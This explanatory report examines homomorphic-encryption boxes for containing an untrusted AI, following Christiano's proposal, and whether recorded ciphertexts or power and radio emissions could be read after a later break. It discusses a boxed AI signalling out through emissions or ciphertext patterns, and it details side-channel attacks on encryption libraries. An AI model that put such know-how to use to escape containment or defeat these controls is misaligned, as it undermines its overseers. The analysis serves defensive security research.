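# Recorded emissions from homomorphic evaluation and future breaks of the encryption

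## Homomorphic AI boxes and what their encryption promises

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on encrypted data without the secret key. The machine takes ciphertexts (encrypted values), adds and multiplies them, and returns new ciphertexts. Decrypting these with the secret key gives the same result as doing the computation on the plaintexts (the values before encryption). A scheme is "fully" homomorphic if it allows any computation, and Craig Gentry constructed the first such scheme in 2009. The usual purpose is private outsourcing. For example, a hospital can send encrypted records to a rented computer and receive encrypted results, while the computer's owner learns nothing about the patients.

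A homomorphic AI box uses the same tool for containment. Its operators keep an AI program they consider dangerous encrypted while it runs, and they decrypt at most a small output that has passed a check. The design is meant to address physical risks as well as software ones. A working computer draws power, gives off heat and radio waves, and sometimes makes audible noise, in patterns that depend on the values it is processing. These emissions might reveal something about the program to an outsider, and a sufficiently clever program might use them to affect the outside world. If the machine handles only ciphertexts, the patterns should be useless to anyone who cannot break the encryption.

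People can store emissions and ciphertexts, and encryption schemes are sometimes broken, so a recording that nobody can read when the computation runs may become readable decades later. How much that matters depends on what the encryption guarantees and against whom.

### Christiano's proposal

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's 2010 LessWrong post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. Christiano imagined someone who has the design of a self-improving AI, does not trust it, and wants it to solve one problem. He argued that taking away its screen and network connection is not enough, because it still needs a computer to run on, and nobody can say what a superintelligence might do with radiation and heat.

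1. The operators generate a public key and a secret key. The machine that will run the AI gets the public key, and the secret key stays isolated from it.
2. The operators encrypt the AI's code, together with any data they want it to study.
3. The machine runs the encrypted code for a limited time. Whatever the AI outputs is a ciphertext.
4. The operators shut the AI down. The machine then runs a checking program on the encrypted output, still without decrypting anything, and the verdict is a single encrypted bit.
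5. The operators decrypt that one bit. If the output failed the check, they decrypt nothing else. If it passed, they decrypt the approved output and nothing more.

In Christiano's example, the AI must output the code of a second AI that the checker can certify as "friendly", meaning reliably safe for people. The machine runs this second AI under encryption as well, and the operators decrypt only its message. Several readers replied that such a certificate might be harder to devise than a safe AI. Christiano agreed that certification is probably very difficult and presented the box as a general quarantine, useful wherever a program can verify an answer automatically. For instance, the operators could ask for a short program that correctly predicts a set of physical data, and learn only whether the AI found one. When a question has several correct answers, the AI's choice among them gives it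 a little influence over the reader.

The scheme can hide a program, which some readers also doubted because homomorphic encryption hides data. A program is data for an interpreter, the software that reads and runs code. The interpreter is public and runs unencrypted, and the AI's code is its encrypted input.

An ordinary computer reads a value and uses it to choose the next step, but a machine that holds only ciphertexts cannot read the values. When a hidden bit c selects between results x and y, the machine computes both and combines them as c·x + (1 − c)·y. When the program looks up one memory cell, the machine has to process every cell that the lookup could refer to. The sequence of operations is therefore the same for any two programs of the same length and running time.

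Homomorphic encryption makes programs run much more slowly. Christiano guessed in the discussion under his post that, with the cryptography of the time and dedicated hardware, a program might run "only a couple billion times slower". A later critique, *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024), puts the overhead at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times and concludes that the method is impractical for the foreseeable future. Christiano later commented that he still thought the cryptography sound but no longer endorsed the proposal or found it interesting. These objections do not affect the security claim.

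### Encrypting one value with noise

Current homomorphic schemes rest on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding a secret vector from noisy linear equations. All arithmetic takes place modulo some number q, so that after q − 1 the count starts again at 0. The secret key is a vector s. To encrypt a message m, which is one of the numbers 0 to t − 1, the sender picks a random vector a and a small random error e, and computes

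b = ⟨a,s⟩ + e + (q/t)·m mod q.

Here ⟨a,s⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). The factor q/t spaces the possible messages far apart, so a small error cannot turn one into another. To decrypt, the key holder subtracts ⟨a,s⟩ from b and rounds to the nearest multiple of q/t.

With q = 64 and t = 4, the spacing is 16. The secret in this example is s = (3, 7). Encrypting m = 1 with a = (10, 25) and e = 2 gives an inner product of 3·10 + 7·25 = 205, which is 13 modulo 64, so b = 13 + 2 + 16 = 31. Encrypting m = 2 with a = (41, 6) and e = −1 gives an inner product of 3·41 + 7·6 = 165, which is 37 modulo 64, so b = 37 − 1 + 32 = 68, which is 4 modulo 64.

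A machine that does not know s can add the two messages without decrypting them, by adding the ciphertexts entry by entry. The result is a = (51, 31) and b = 35. The key holder computes ⟨a,s⟩ = 370, which is 50 modulo 64, and subtracts it from b to get 35 − 50 = −15, which is 49 modulo 64. The nearest multiple of 16 is 48, and 48/16 = 3, the sum of the messages 1 and 2.

The errors, 2 and −1, have also added up to 1. Decryption works as long as the total error stays below half the spacing, here 8, and multiplication increases the error much faster than addition. To allow long computations, fully homomorphic schemes give the machine an evaluation key, which is public and includes encryptions of the secret key. The machine can use this key to run the decryption procedure under encryption, which replaces a noisy ciphertext with a less noisy one of the same value.

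The error also protects the secret. Without it, each encryption of a known message would give an exact linear equation in the entries of s, and an attacker could solve for them by Gaussian elimination with a few such equations. Elimination fails on the noisy equations because it multiplies and combines the errors until they hide the answer. In the toy example, an attacker can instead try all 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible secrets, but a real scheme uses vectors with hundreds of entries or more, which makes trying every secret infeasible.

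In the simplest public-key version of the toy case, the public key is a list of encryptions of zero, and anyone can encrypt by adding up a random selection of them and then adding (q/t)·m. If no error in the list exceeds 2 in size, a wrong guess for the secret key s will usually fail to fit any given entry, and a dozen entries almost always leave exactly one candidate that fits them all. The public key therefore determines the secret key, and only the amount of computation needed to find the secret key protects it.

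### A game between two encrypted programs

Cryptographers call an encryption scheme semantically secure if no efficient algorithm can extract any information about the plaintext from the ciphertext except the plaintext's length. They define this precisely using a game, which one can play with programs in the case of an AI box.

A challenger generates the keys and gives the adversary all the public material, including the evaluation key. The adversary chooses two programs of the same length, such as the dangerous AI and a program that counts to a billion and stops. The challenger tosses a coin to pick one of the two, encrypts it, and gives the adversary the ciphertext. The adversary may do anything with the ciphertext, including run it, and must then guess which program it contains. The scheme is semantically secure if every efficient adversary's chance of guessing correctly exceeds one half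 by at most a negligible amount. "Efficient" means that the adversary's running time grows at most as a polynomial in the security parameter λ, which sets the size of the keys, and "negligible" means smaller than 1/λ^d for every fixed d once λ is large enough.

Encryption must be random to meet this standard. If each program had only one possible ciphertext, the adversary could encrypt both programs with the public key and compare the results with the ciphertext it was given. The randomness must also stay secret. One of Christiano's readers suggested that an AI that knew its own public key could search for data whose ciphertexts form a meaningful pattern, and so send messages to the outside through them. The reply was that the AI cannot predict what its data will look like once encrypted, because it has no access to the random numbers used to encrypt it.

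### From the ciphertext to the emissions

The game concerns ciphertexts, but a box must also keep its power draw and radio waves uninformative. This follows almost directly from the security of the ciphertexts, because the machine's emissions during a run depend only on the hardware, the public interpreter, the public key, the evaluation key, the ciphertext of the program, the number of steps, and random physical disturbance. These factors include neither the plaintext program nor the secret key. Anyone with the same ciphertext and public material could therefore repeat the run on identical hardware, or simulate that hardware, and obtain emissions with the same statistical distribution.

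Suppose an efficient method, R, can use a recording of the machine's emissions to tell whether the encrypted program was the dangerous AI or the counting program, with probability 1/2 + ε of being right. An adversary in the game could run the challenge ciphertext, record the emissions and submit R's answer as the guess, winning with the same probability. If the scheme is semantically secure, ε must be negligible, so R is essentially no better than random guessing.

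Christiano stated the conclusion for effects as well as readings, writing that a homomorphically encrypted AI, far enough from the secret key, has "no computationally detectable effect on the rest of the world". If the machine's heat had different consequences when the AI was plotting than when it was idle, an observer could watch for the difference and win the game. A later commenter proposed a counterexample in which the AI pauses and resumes in a rhythm, like Morse code, that shows up in the power draw. Christiano answered that an encrypted computation cannot be given the ability to pause. The machine carries out the same fixed list of operations whatever the hidden values are.

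In most cryptographic devices, the hardware handles the key and may leak it, so a proof about the mathematics gives no assurance about the hardware. In a homomorphic AI box, the machine that does the long computation never has the key, so the security argument still applies even if that machine leaks everything it holds.

The argument requires the two programs to match in length and number of steps, which the operators can arrange by padding. It also covers only the evaluation, the computing done on ciphertexts. Encrypting the code and decrypting the result involve the plaintext or the secret key, and the argument doesn't cover emissions from those steps. Christiano noted that a powerful AI might recover the key from radiation given off when the operators use it, and for the "exceptionally paranoid" he suggested going as far as shredding the key. The operators also deliberately reveal whatever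 they decrypt. Christiano thought the scheme's weak point was the test of the output, and that the quarantine would hold unless his computational assumptions were wrong.

### "No efficient algorithm known now"

The encryption's security depends on those assumptions. The definition of semantic security covers every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet. Cryptographers can prove only a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break the scheme efficiently could also solve LWE efficiently. For schemes with an evaluation key, they usually also have to assume that encryptions of the secret key under itself reveal nothing. Nobody has proved that LWE is hard. Such a proof would also settle a major open question in mathematics by showing that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly cannot be solved quickly. The evidence that LWE is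 hard is that many able people have looked for an efficient algorithm and not found one.

Operators can therefore vouch only that no efficient algorithm is known on the day of a run, which is weaker than what the definition requires. If an efficient algorithm for LWE exists, it existed that day too, even if it is discovered later, and the emissions could have been readable all along to anyone who knew it. Any fixed key size can also become breakable without a new algorithm, because the best known attack takes a finite number of operations and computers get cheaper.

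In the discussion under his post, Christiano listed ways he might be wrong: an error in the proof, physics that differs from what physicists expect, a problem that turns out to be easy for quantum computers, or too much optimism about how much computation the best attack would need. He added that if he was right, an AI would have no opportunity to outthink him. One reader thought that all cryptographic schemes so far had fallen or would eventually fall. Another put the probability that secure homomorphic encryption exists at about 75 per cent, given P ≠ NP. That figure is a guess, and anyone else would probably have to guess too. Fifteen more years of work on LWE have produced more failed attacks, which are some evidence of security, but no proof.

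### Secrecy that computing power cannot undo

The one-time pad, a very simple cipher, meets a stronger standard. The sender writes the message m as a string of bits, draws a key k of the same length by tossing a fair coin for each bit, and sends c = m ⊕ k. The operation ⊕, called "exclusive or", flips a bit of the message wherever the key has a 1. The receiver applies the same key to c to recover m. With the message 1011 and the key 0110, the ciphertext is 1101.

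An eavesdropper who intercepts 1101 can try all sixteen keys. The key 0110 gives 1011, the key 1101 gives 0000, the key 0010 gives 1111, and so on through every four-bit message, each of them once. Since all the keys were equally likely, the ciphertext favours no message over another. In symbols, for every message m and ciphertext c,

Pr[M = m | C = c] = Pr[M = m].

The mathematician Claude Shannon called this perfect secrecy. The ciphertext carries no information about the plaintext, no matter how much computing power the reader has. Searching all 4,096 secrets in the toy LWE scheme reveals one that fits the public key, but an exhaustive search here produces a list of every possible message. A faster computer or a better algorithm would only produce that list sooner.

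The pad is poorly suited to a box, however. The key must be as long as everything it protects, and the sender can use it only once. Reusing it for two messages reveals their XOR, because the key cancels in c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂. A machine can add padded bits without the key, but it has no comparable way to multiply them, and general computation needs both operations.

*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a LessWrong post of 19 July 2026, tries to get the stronger guarantee by replacing the homomorphic encryption in Christiano's scheme with secure multi-party computation, a technique from the 1980s in which several parties jointly compute on data that none of them can read. The owner splits the AI's code into three shares and sends each to a different party. A single share is statistically independent of the code, as with the pad, so no future algorithm can extract the code from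 a recording of one party's machine. The method is also much faster than homomorphic encryption. In the post's demonstration, a simple grid simulation ran at about a third of its normal speed. But any two shares together determine the code, so someone who records two parties' machines can recover all of it without solving a hard problem. The scheme's secrecy therefore depends on no one recording two of the machines, rather than on an assumption about mathematics. The same author had earlier tried to design a perfectly secret box on a quantum computer, but found the underlying protocol to be flawed.

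For a box that runs on a single machine under homomorphic encryption, the computational guarantee remains the one on offer.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

An eavesdropper who cannot read an encrypted message can store it cheaply and decrypt it if someone later finds an attack on the cipher. Intelligence services and their opponents have long known that a computational guarantee leaves stored data exposed in this way. Security specialists call the strategy "harvest now, decrypt later". Their main concern is the quantum computer, because a large enough one would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key methods that have protected most internet traffic for decades. Any other successful attack on the cipher would also let the eavesdropper read the stored messages.

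The danger depends on how long the contents stay sensitive. A password that its owner changes next month is a poor target, while diplomatic cables, medical records and weapon designs may still matter in thirty years. Changing ciphers protects only what people encrypt afterwards, so the remedy is to change early. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is just now choosing replacements for RSA and elliptic curves. In the best case, Green argued, the mathematical problems that survive will have earned more trust. His argument holds for systems that can still switch, but anyone who recorded a box last year will still have the ciphertext under the old encryption.

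A homomorphic box is open to the same strategy. According to the argument about emissions, an eavesdropper learns no more from them than from the ciphertexts and public keys. This is an excellent guarantee while nobody can read the ciphertexts, but once someone can, it no longer protects emissions recorded years earlier. A quantum computer that could decrypt archived RSA traffic would not, as far as anyone knows, also decrypt a recorded box, because there is no known efficient quantum algorithm for LWE. Decrypting the box would take a new discovery, which may never come.

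Such a discovery would also release different material. A decrypted cable discloses what two people once said to each other, while a decrypted box might disclose the code of an AI that its operators thought too dangerous to run in the open, along with everything it computed, including any output that failed the check. The check in Christiano's scheme controls only what the operators decrypt, so it would not stop a stranger from reading the ciphertexts by other means.

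## What a recording of the machine contains

Reading a box years after it ran requires a record of the run. The record can be a copy of the ciphertexts, a copy of the public and evaluation keys, or a trace, which is a stored measurement of the machine's emissions over time. Copies are exact and fairly small. Traces are noisy and very large, but someone without access to the files can sometimes get one.

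### Copies and measurements

Ciphertexts are ordinary files, and the machine keeps the encrypted program on disk and in memory after the operators send it. Anyone who taps the connection, steals a backup or controls the host can copy every ciphertext exactly. That person can also copy the public key and the evaluation key, which the operators have no reason to hide. The keys are worth storing because anyone who later computes the secret key from the public key can decrypt everything the operators encrypted under that key pair.

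A trace is a long list of readings taken at regular intervals, such as the voltage across a small resistor in the power supply or the signal in an antenna beside the chip. The eavesdropper first has to infer from these readings which numbers the machine was processing, because the trace does not contain the ciphertexts directly.

A recording can be useful without covering the whole run. Evaluation normally follows a fixed public procedure with no random choices, so the encrypted program, its encrypted data and the evaluation key determine every ciphertext the machine produces afterwards. Someone who can decrypt the program can also run it unencrypted, far faster than the machine did. The input ciphertexts are therefore the most worth stealing, and a trace of the machine's later work is useful mainly for what it reveals about the inputs.

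### How a trace depends on the numbers

The power that a circuit uses varies with the activity of its transistors. Measurements of it therefore contain information about both the operations and the data, as Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011), in *Introduction to differential power analysis*, explain. The simplest model of this dependence uses the Hamming weight of a number, which is the count of ones in its binary form. The number 13 is 1101 in binary and has weight 3, while 8 is 1000 and has weight 1. In the Hamming-weight model, the power reading at the moment when the machine handles a number x is

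P = c·w(x) + d + r,

where w(x) is the weight of x, c and d are constants of the device, and r is random noise. A variant, the Hamming distance, counts the bits that change when a new value replaces an old one. Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, derived their attack from this variant. Attackers usually apply the same two models to radio emissions as to power, according to Peeters, Standaert and Quisquater, in *Power and Electromagnetic Analysis*.

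The weight of a number contains much less information than the number itself. Of the 256 possible values of a byte, 70 have weight 4. For a random 60-bit number, even a perfect reading of the weight provides only about 4 bits of information. The attacker therefore needs readings from several operations on the same value. Suppose a four-bit number x has weight 2, so it must be 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 or 12. If the machine also computes 3x and the trace shows a weight of 4, only 5, 9 and 10 remain. If it then computes 5x and the trace shows a weight of 4, x must be 9.

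Correlation power analysis does this statistically. The attacker picks an operation that combines a known number with an unknown one, calculates the weight that each possible value of the unknown would produce, and keeps the value whose predictions best match the measurements. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes these steps for an ordinary cipher, where the unknown number is part of the secret key. In a homomorphic evaluation, the unknown numbers are entries of ciphertexts, and the known ones come from the evaluation key and from constants in the software.

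The number of measurements an attacker needs depends on how strong the signal is compared with the noise, as the chip-security company Rambus points out in a white paper (2015). Suppose that each extra 1 in the value's binary form raises the reading by one unit and that the noise has a standard deviation of ten units. A single reading then reveals very little about the number of 1s. Averaging n readings of the same operation on the same value divides the noise by √n, so 10,000 readings reduce it to a tenth of a unit, which is small enough to determine the number of 1s.

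A box offers many such repeats. Every lookup makes the machine process all the cells it could refer to, so each ciphertext of the program may pass through the processor a billion times in a run of a billion steps, and parts of the calculation on it are the same every time. The entries of the evaluation key also pass through the processor, and the attacker, who knows them, can use them to calibrate the model on the machine under attack. Averaging cannot remove a disturbance that recurs in the same way at every repeat.

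An attacker who recovers the data from a recording gets ciphertexts and must still break the encryption, because the emissions from homomorphic evaluation reveal no more than the ciphertexts and public keys do.

### How exact the recovered ciphertext must be

Values inferred from a trace will contain mistakes. How many of them matter depends on how closely a recovered ciphertext must match the original for someone who has obtained the secret key to decrypt it. The following calculation is original to this report and uses only the decryption formula for learning with errors.

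Suppose that the eavesdropper has a + α in place of a, and b + β in place of b. Subtracting the inner product gives

(b + β) − ⟨a + α, s⟩ = (q/t)·m + e + β − ⟨α,s⟩ mod q.

The mistakes add to the error e that the sender included on purpose. Rounding removes the total error as long as its absolute value is below q/(2t). In the toy scheme with q = 64, t = 4 and s = (3, 7), the ciphertext a = (10, 25), b = 31 encrypts the message 1. An eavesdropper who misreads the 25 as 26 computes an inner product of 212, which is 20 modulo 64, and gets 31 − 20 = 11. The nearest multiple of 16 is 16, so the message still comes out as 1. Misreading the 25 as 27 gives 4 instead, which rounds to 0, so the message comes out wrong.

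Practical schemes use a ring version of LWE, in which a, b and s are polynomials with N coefficients each, and one ciphertext holds up to N messages. The formula above applies to each message, with N terms in the inner product. A large but realistic case has N = 65,536, a modulus q of about 1,500 bits, and t = 2, so each message is one bit and the allowance for errors is q/4. The secret is ternary, meaning that each entry is −1, 0 or 1, here with equal probability. These small entries help the eavesdropper because no mistake gets multiplied by a large number.

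If the eavesdropper knows the k leading bits of every coefficient and guesses the middle of the remaining range, each mistake is at most q/2^(k+1), with a standard deviation of q/(2^k·√12). About two thirds of the secret's entries are nonzero, so roughly 43,700 mistakes add up and partly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation √43,700 times that of one mistake, or about 60·q/2^k.

| Leading bits known per coefficient | Allowance q/4 divided by the standard deviation | Expected wrong message bits out of 65,536 |
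|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.1 | about 2,200 |
| 10 | 4.2 | one or two |
| 11 | 8.5 | practically none |
| 12 | 17 | practically none |

The eavesdropper needs only the twelve leading bits of each 1,500-bit coefficient, less than 1 per cent of it, even if e has grown to half of the allowance during the evaluation. A cruder check gives a figure of the same order, since 18 leading bits would keep the sum of all 65,536 mistakes down to q/8 even if they all had the same sign. Each doubling of t requires one more bit.

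This assumes that the secret key comes from somewhere else, such as an attack on an exact copy of the public key. The rounded ciphertexts would be a poor starting point for recovering the key, because rounding adds noise to the equations.

### Remainders and transformed values

Software usually uses a modulus q that is a product of primes, and stores a long coefficient as its remainders modulo each prime. *Leaking Secrets in Homomorphic Encryption with Side-Channel Attacks* (Aydin and Aysu) describes a setting of Microsoft's SEAL, a widely used homomorphic encryption library, that builds a 109-bit modulus from three primes of 30 bits and one of 19. A 1,500-bit modulus could be built from 25 primes of 60 bits each.

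The eavesdropper needs every stored remainder exactly to recover even the leading bits of a coefficient, because a small error in one remainder can change the coefficient by a large amount. For example, with q = 7 × 11 = 77, the number 50 has remainders 1 modulo 7 and 6 modulo 11. If the eavesdropper knows only the leading bits of the second remainder and misreads the 6 as a 7, the remainders give 29 instead of 50.

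If a ciphertext's error e is small, a dozen leading bits of its remainders modulo a single 60-bit prime p are enough for decryption. This works because the decryption formula also holds modulo each prime separately, and with t = 2 the part that carries the message is again either 0 or about p/2. The error must be well below p/4, a condition that freshly encrypted ciphertexts, including those that hold the program, easily meet. After a few multiplications, e outgrows a single prime, and the eavesdropper then has to combine exact remainders modulo enough primes for their product to exceed four times e.

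Libraries also keep polynomials in a transformed form that makes multiplication faster. The number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses whole numbers modulo a prime, turns the N coefficients into N new values, each of which depends on all the old ones. For two coefficients modulo 17, one such transform turns (x₀, x₁) into x₀ + 4x₁ and x₀ − 4x₁, so (3, 5) becomes (6, 0). An eavesdropper who reads the 6 as a 7 and reverses the transform gets 12 for the first coefficient instead of 3. An approximate reading of transformed values is therefore useless. However, evaluation software converts between the two forms many times in a run, so a trace of the whole run also covers the moments when the machine handles ordinary coefficients.

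### How much there is to store

The ciphertext in the calculation consists of 2 × 65,536 coefficients of 1,500 bits each, or about 25 megabytes. It holds at most 65,536 message bits, or 8 kilobytes. Encryption therefore makes the data 3,000 times larger, and a one-gigabyte program becomes three terabytes of ciphertext. An eavesdropper who counts on getting the secret key later could keep only the twelve leading bits of each coefficient. That reduces the ciphertext to about 0.2 megabytes and the encrypted program to 24 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The eavesdropper should also keep exact copies of the public key, which is a pair of polynomials like a ciphertext and so takes up megabytes, and of the evaluation key, which contains a number of such pairs.

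Traces take up far more space. One sensor that takes a billion one-byte samples a second produces about 86 terabytes a day, or more than 31 petabytes a year. A well-funded organisation could store that. It could also save most of the space by aligning the traces of repeated stretches of the computation as they arrive and keeping only the averages.

One sensor cannot capture everything that a fast machine does. It delivers at most 8 billion bits a second, most of them noise, while a processor that works through 100 gigabytes of ciphertext a second handles 800 billion bits. An attacker would have to record the same computation repeatedly, use more sensors, or target only the small share of bits that decryption needs.

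### The 131-B2 cipher machine

When a machine generates keys, encrypts or decrypts, it handles the secret key, the plaintext, or the random numbers that conceal the plaintext. A recording of these steps can reveal the plaintext immediately, without any advance in mathematics.

The best-known early case involved a cipher with perfect secrecy. During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted teletype messages with one-time tapes, a form of the one-time pad, and used a Bell Telephone device called the 131-B2 to combine message and key. *TEMPEST*, a declassified NSA history, recounts that a researcher at a Bell laboratory noticed a spike on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the room each time the machine stepped. On closer examination, he found that he could read the message from the spikes.

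The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit this outside a laboratory and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher centre, and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had about 75 per cent of the text the centre had been processing. The Signal Corps warned its commanders to control a zone around their equipment, but the problem was largely forgotten until the CIA rediscovered it in 1951. The CIA reported reading plain text about a quarter of a mile down the signal line.

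One attempted repair failed in a way that fits the Hamming-weight model. A teletype character consists of five on-or-off elements, and each had produced its own small spike. Engineers changed the equipment so that all the relays operated at once, producing a single spike for each character. But the spike's size varied with the character, and according to NSA, analysts could still read it quickly.

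The one-time tape was mathematically sound, but the mixer leaked because both the plaintext and the key passed through it. That never happens on a machine that only evaluates ciphertexts.

### A single trace of encryption

The first published physical attack on homomorphic encryption itself also targets a step that handles plaintext. In 2022, Aydin, Karabulut and colleagues, in *RevEAL*, showed that the power consumption of one encryption in SEAL could reveal the message. The scheme they attacked produces a ciphertext of two parts,

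c₀ = Δ·m + p₀·u + e₁ and c₁ = p₁·u + e₂ mod q,

where p₀ and p₁ are the public key, u is a random polynomial, e₁ and e₂ are the errors, and Δ is q/t rounded down. Someone who learns both errors can solve the second equation for u and then the first for m. The secret key is not needed at any point.

SEAL version 3.2 drew each error from a bell-shaped distribution and then executed different instructions depending on whether the error was positive, negative or zero. The power trace showed which instructions ran. Every encryption draws new errors, so an attacker cannot average over several runs and must work from a single trace. The team first ran the drawing step 220,000 times to learn what each value looked like in a trace, then used 25,000 more traces to measure how often a single one was enough to identify an error.

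The attack always identified the sign of the error correctly, but it was less reliable at finding the exact value. It correctly identified an error of −1 in about 96 per cent of cases and an error of +1 in about 32 per cent. Negative errors were easier to identify because the software also reversed their sign, which gave the attacker a second operation on the same number to observe. For instance, −2 and −3 have the same Hamming weight in the computer's representation, but 2 and 3 do not, so reversing the sign helps to distinguish them.

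Aydin and colleagues then estimated the work left for an attacker who used these hints in a standard lattice attack, the best known kind of attack on LWE. The estimate fell from 2^128 operations to 2^4.4, or about 21. With the signs alone, it fell only to about 2^84. The 2^4.4 figure may be too low, because the examples given for the estimate treat small positive errors as almost certain, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 32 per cent. The leak was still serious, since even the signs alone removed about 44 bits of security.

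The experiment took place under favourable conditions. The target was a simple processor on a programmable chip running at 1.5 megahertz, and the oscilloscope took a billion samples a second, nearly 700 for every clock cycle. At that rate, it would take only one sample every three cycles of a 3-gigahertz server processor. The team also prepared and attacked the same device, and Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that other devices and higher speeds might require more complicated methods and better equipment. SEAL had meanwhile changed its sampling code in version 3.6, released in December 2020. The Hacker News (2022) quoted Kim Laine of Microsoft as saying that the library now draws errors from a different distribution unless the user switches the old one on.

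In a homomorphic AI box, the message m would be a piece of the AI's code. If a leaky library encrypted that piece, a recording of the emissions could expose it the same day, however strong the encryption was.

### Keys, clients and decryption

Later work found leaks in other steps, including key generation, which Aydin and Aysu attacked in SEAL version 4.1, the newest at the time. Each coefficient of the secret key is −1, 0 or 1, and the software passes the coefficients through the number-theoretic transform. Using one trace from a small ARM processor and a neural network trained on earlier traces, the attack identified each coefficient with 98.3 per cent accuracy, or 98.6 per cent when the compiler had optimised the code. Inserting random delays did not stop it. The key in the experiment had 4,096 coefficients, so even at 98.6 per cent accuracy an attacker would still have to find and correct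 about 57 wrong values. A leaked key is more damaging than a leak from a single encryption, because it can decrypt every ciphertext made under that key.

Two more recent attacks target hybrid homomorphic encryption. To save work and bandwidth, the client encrypts its data with a light conventional cipher, and the server converts the result into homomorphic ciphertexts without decrypting it. The client's cipher key is therefore as sensitive as the data. In *Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption Resistance to Side-Channel Attacks*, Pace, Pelletier and Vaudenay (2026) recovered the 2,048-bit key of one such cipher, Elisabeth-b4, from 35,000 power traces, and from 1,000 when they used templates or machine learning. In *Attacking and Securing Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption Against Power Analysis*, Aikata, Czuprynko and colleagues (2026) recovered the key of another, HERA, from about 40 traces. They predicted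 the Hamming weight of an intermediate result for each of the 65,537 possible values of one key element, kept the value that best matched the traces, and repeated this for all 16 elements.

Both teams also built versions that resist their attacks by splitting each sensitive number into two random shares, neither of which depends on the secret by itself. Operators who used a hybrid scheme to load a large AI program into a box would need this protection on the machine that encrypts the program.

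Decryption uses the same secret key each time, so an attacker can combine many traces. Aydin and colleagues did not attack decryption, because they considered that a fairly straightforward extension of earlier work on lattice cryptography. A box decrypts only a verdict and perhaps one approved output, so an attacker would have few traces to combine, although a single trace can be enough if the device leaks badly.

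Decrypted results can also reveal the key. Pelissier's *New Key-Recovery Attacks Against FHE* explains two attacks from 2024 in which someone who is allowed to request decryptions increases the errors in ciphertexts until the results are wrong, then uses these failures to work out the key. Against one library with non-default settings, the attack took about 20,000 failed decryptions and less than four hours on a laptop, but it would have taken more than 300 years with the default settings. A box that decrypts one bit and then stops gives an attacker almost no decrypted results to work with.

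### Whether anyone has recovered ciphertexts from an evaluation

No published attack appears to have recovered ciphertexts from the traces of a homomorphic evaluation at scale. The attacks on SEAL, Elisabeth-b4 and HERA all target the user's own device, and most ran on small processors far slower and simpler than a machine that could run an encrypted AI.

This is weak evidence that such an attack is hard, because researchers have had little reason to try. In ordinary outsourcing, the evaluating server already has the ciphertexts, and nobody treats them as secret. In the attack on SEAL's encryption, for example, the attacker already knows them. An attacker outside an AI box with no access to its files would, unusually, have a reason to extract the ciphertexts from the emissions.

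Such an attacker would have difficulty recovering the ciphertexts because many processor cores work at once and their signals overlap, each polynomial has tens of thousands of coefficients, and a single reading gives only a few bits about any of them. Aydin and Aysu mention an earlier method for reading values out of the number-theoretic transform and judge that it scales poorly to the large polynomials of homomorphic encryption. But the attacker knows the exact sequence of operations and most of the constants, and can average over a very large number of repeats. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these factors on a real server, so the operators of a box would be prudent to assume that a good enough trace contains the ciphertexts. An eavesdropper who can reach the machine's disk or network connection can copy the ciphertexts exactly and doesn't need a trace.

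## How a later break makes a recording readable

Because the public key determines the secret key, an eavesdropper who has stored a recording can compute the secret key at any later date, given a good enough algorithm or enough computing power.

### From the public key to the plaintext

In the toy scheme with q = 64, t = 4 and s = (3, 7), the public key might include two encryptions of zero, a = (5, 12), b = 34 and a = (20, 9), b = 60. An attacker who writes the unknown secret as (x, y) sees two noisy equations:

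5x + 12y ≈ 34 and 20x + 9y ≈ 60 mod 64.

An attack on LWE takes a long list of such equations and returns the secret, (3, 7). The attacker can confirm this without help because the right secret leaves only small errors, here −1 and 1. For the recorded ciphertext a = (10, 25), b = 31, the attacker then computes 31 − 13 = 18, rounds to 16, and reads the message 1, as the operators would.

Finding the key takes the most computation, and the attacker does it once per key pair. A one-gigabyte program fills about 120,000 of the 25-megabyte ciphertexts in the earlier storage estimate. Decrypting each one takes little more than one polynomial multiplication, so an ordinary computer could probably decrypt the whole program within a day.

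Keeping the public key from outsiders would not prevent this, because the ciphertexts alone contain similar equations. In the toy scheme, the message part of b is always a multiple of 16, so it disappears when the attacker works modulo 16. The ciphertext a = (10, 25), b = 31 becomes 10x + 9y ≈ 15 mod 16, with the same error of 2. These equations are harder to solve because the error is larger relative to the modulus, but the encrypted program contains billions of them.

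### Deleting or changing the key

An attacker who later breaks the encryption computes the secret key from public material. Operators who erase every copy of the key after a run therefore lose their own ability to decrypt without stopping the attacker.

Christiano suggested shredding the key to address other dangers, such as radiation from the computer that uses it. In the discussion under *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a commenter added that whoever holds the key might decrypt a rejected output out of curiosity. Christiano agreed, and hoped that the operators could destroy the original key and keep a "gimped" one that decrypts only legitimate outputs. He thought this was probably impossible on classical computers but possible on quantum ones. Years later he named indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of publishing a working program while hiding how it works, as the more natural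 tool for the whole scheme. Shredding the key protects against later leaks, theft and temptation. A restricted key would also have to hide the full decryption ability, and if that relies on a computational assumption, a later break could expose the ability to anyone with a recording of the restricted key.

Changing keys in the middle of a run gives limited protection. The machine cannot decrypt and re-encrypt the data, so the operators give it a switching key, which encrypts the old secret key under the new one. An attacker who finds the last secret key can decrypt the switching keys one after another and recover every earlier secret key. Even the first secret key alone is enough for an attacker to read the initial program and run it.

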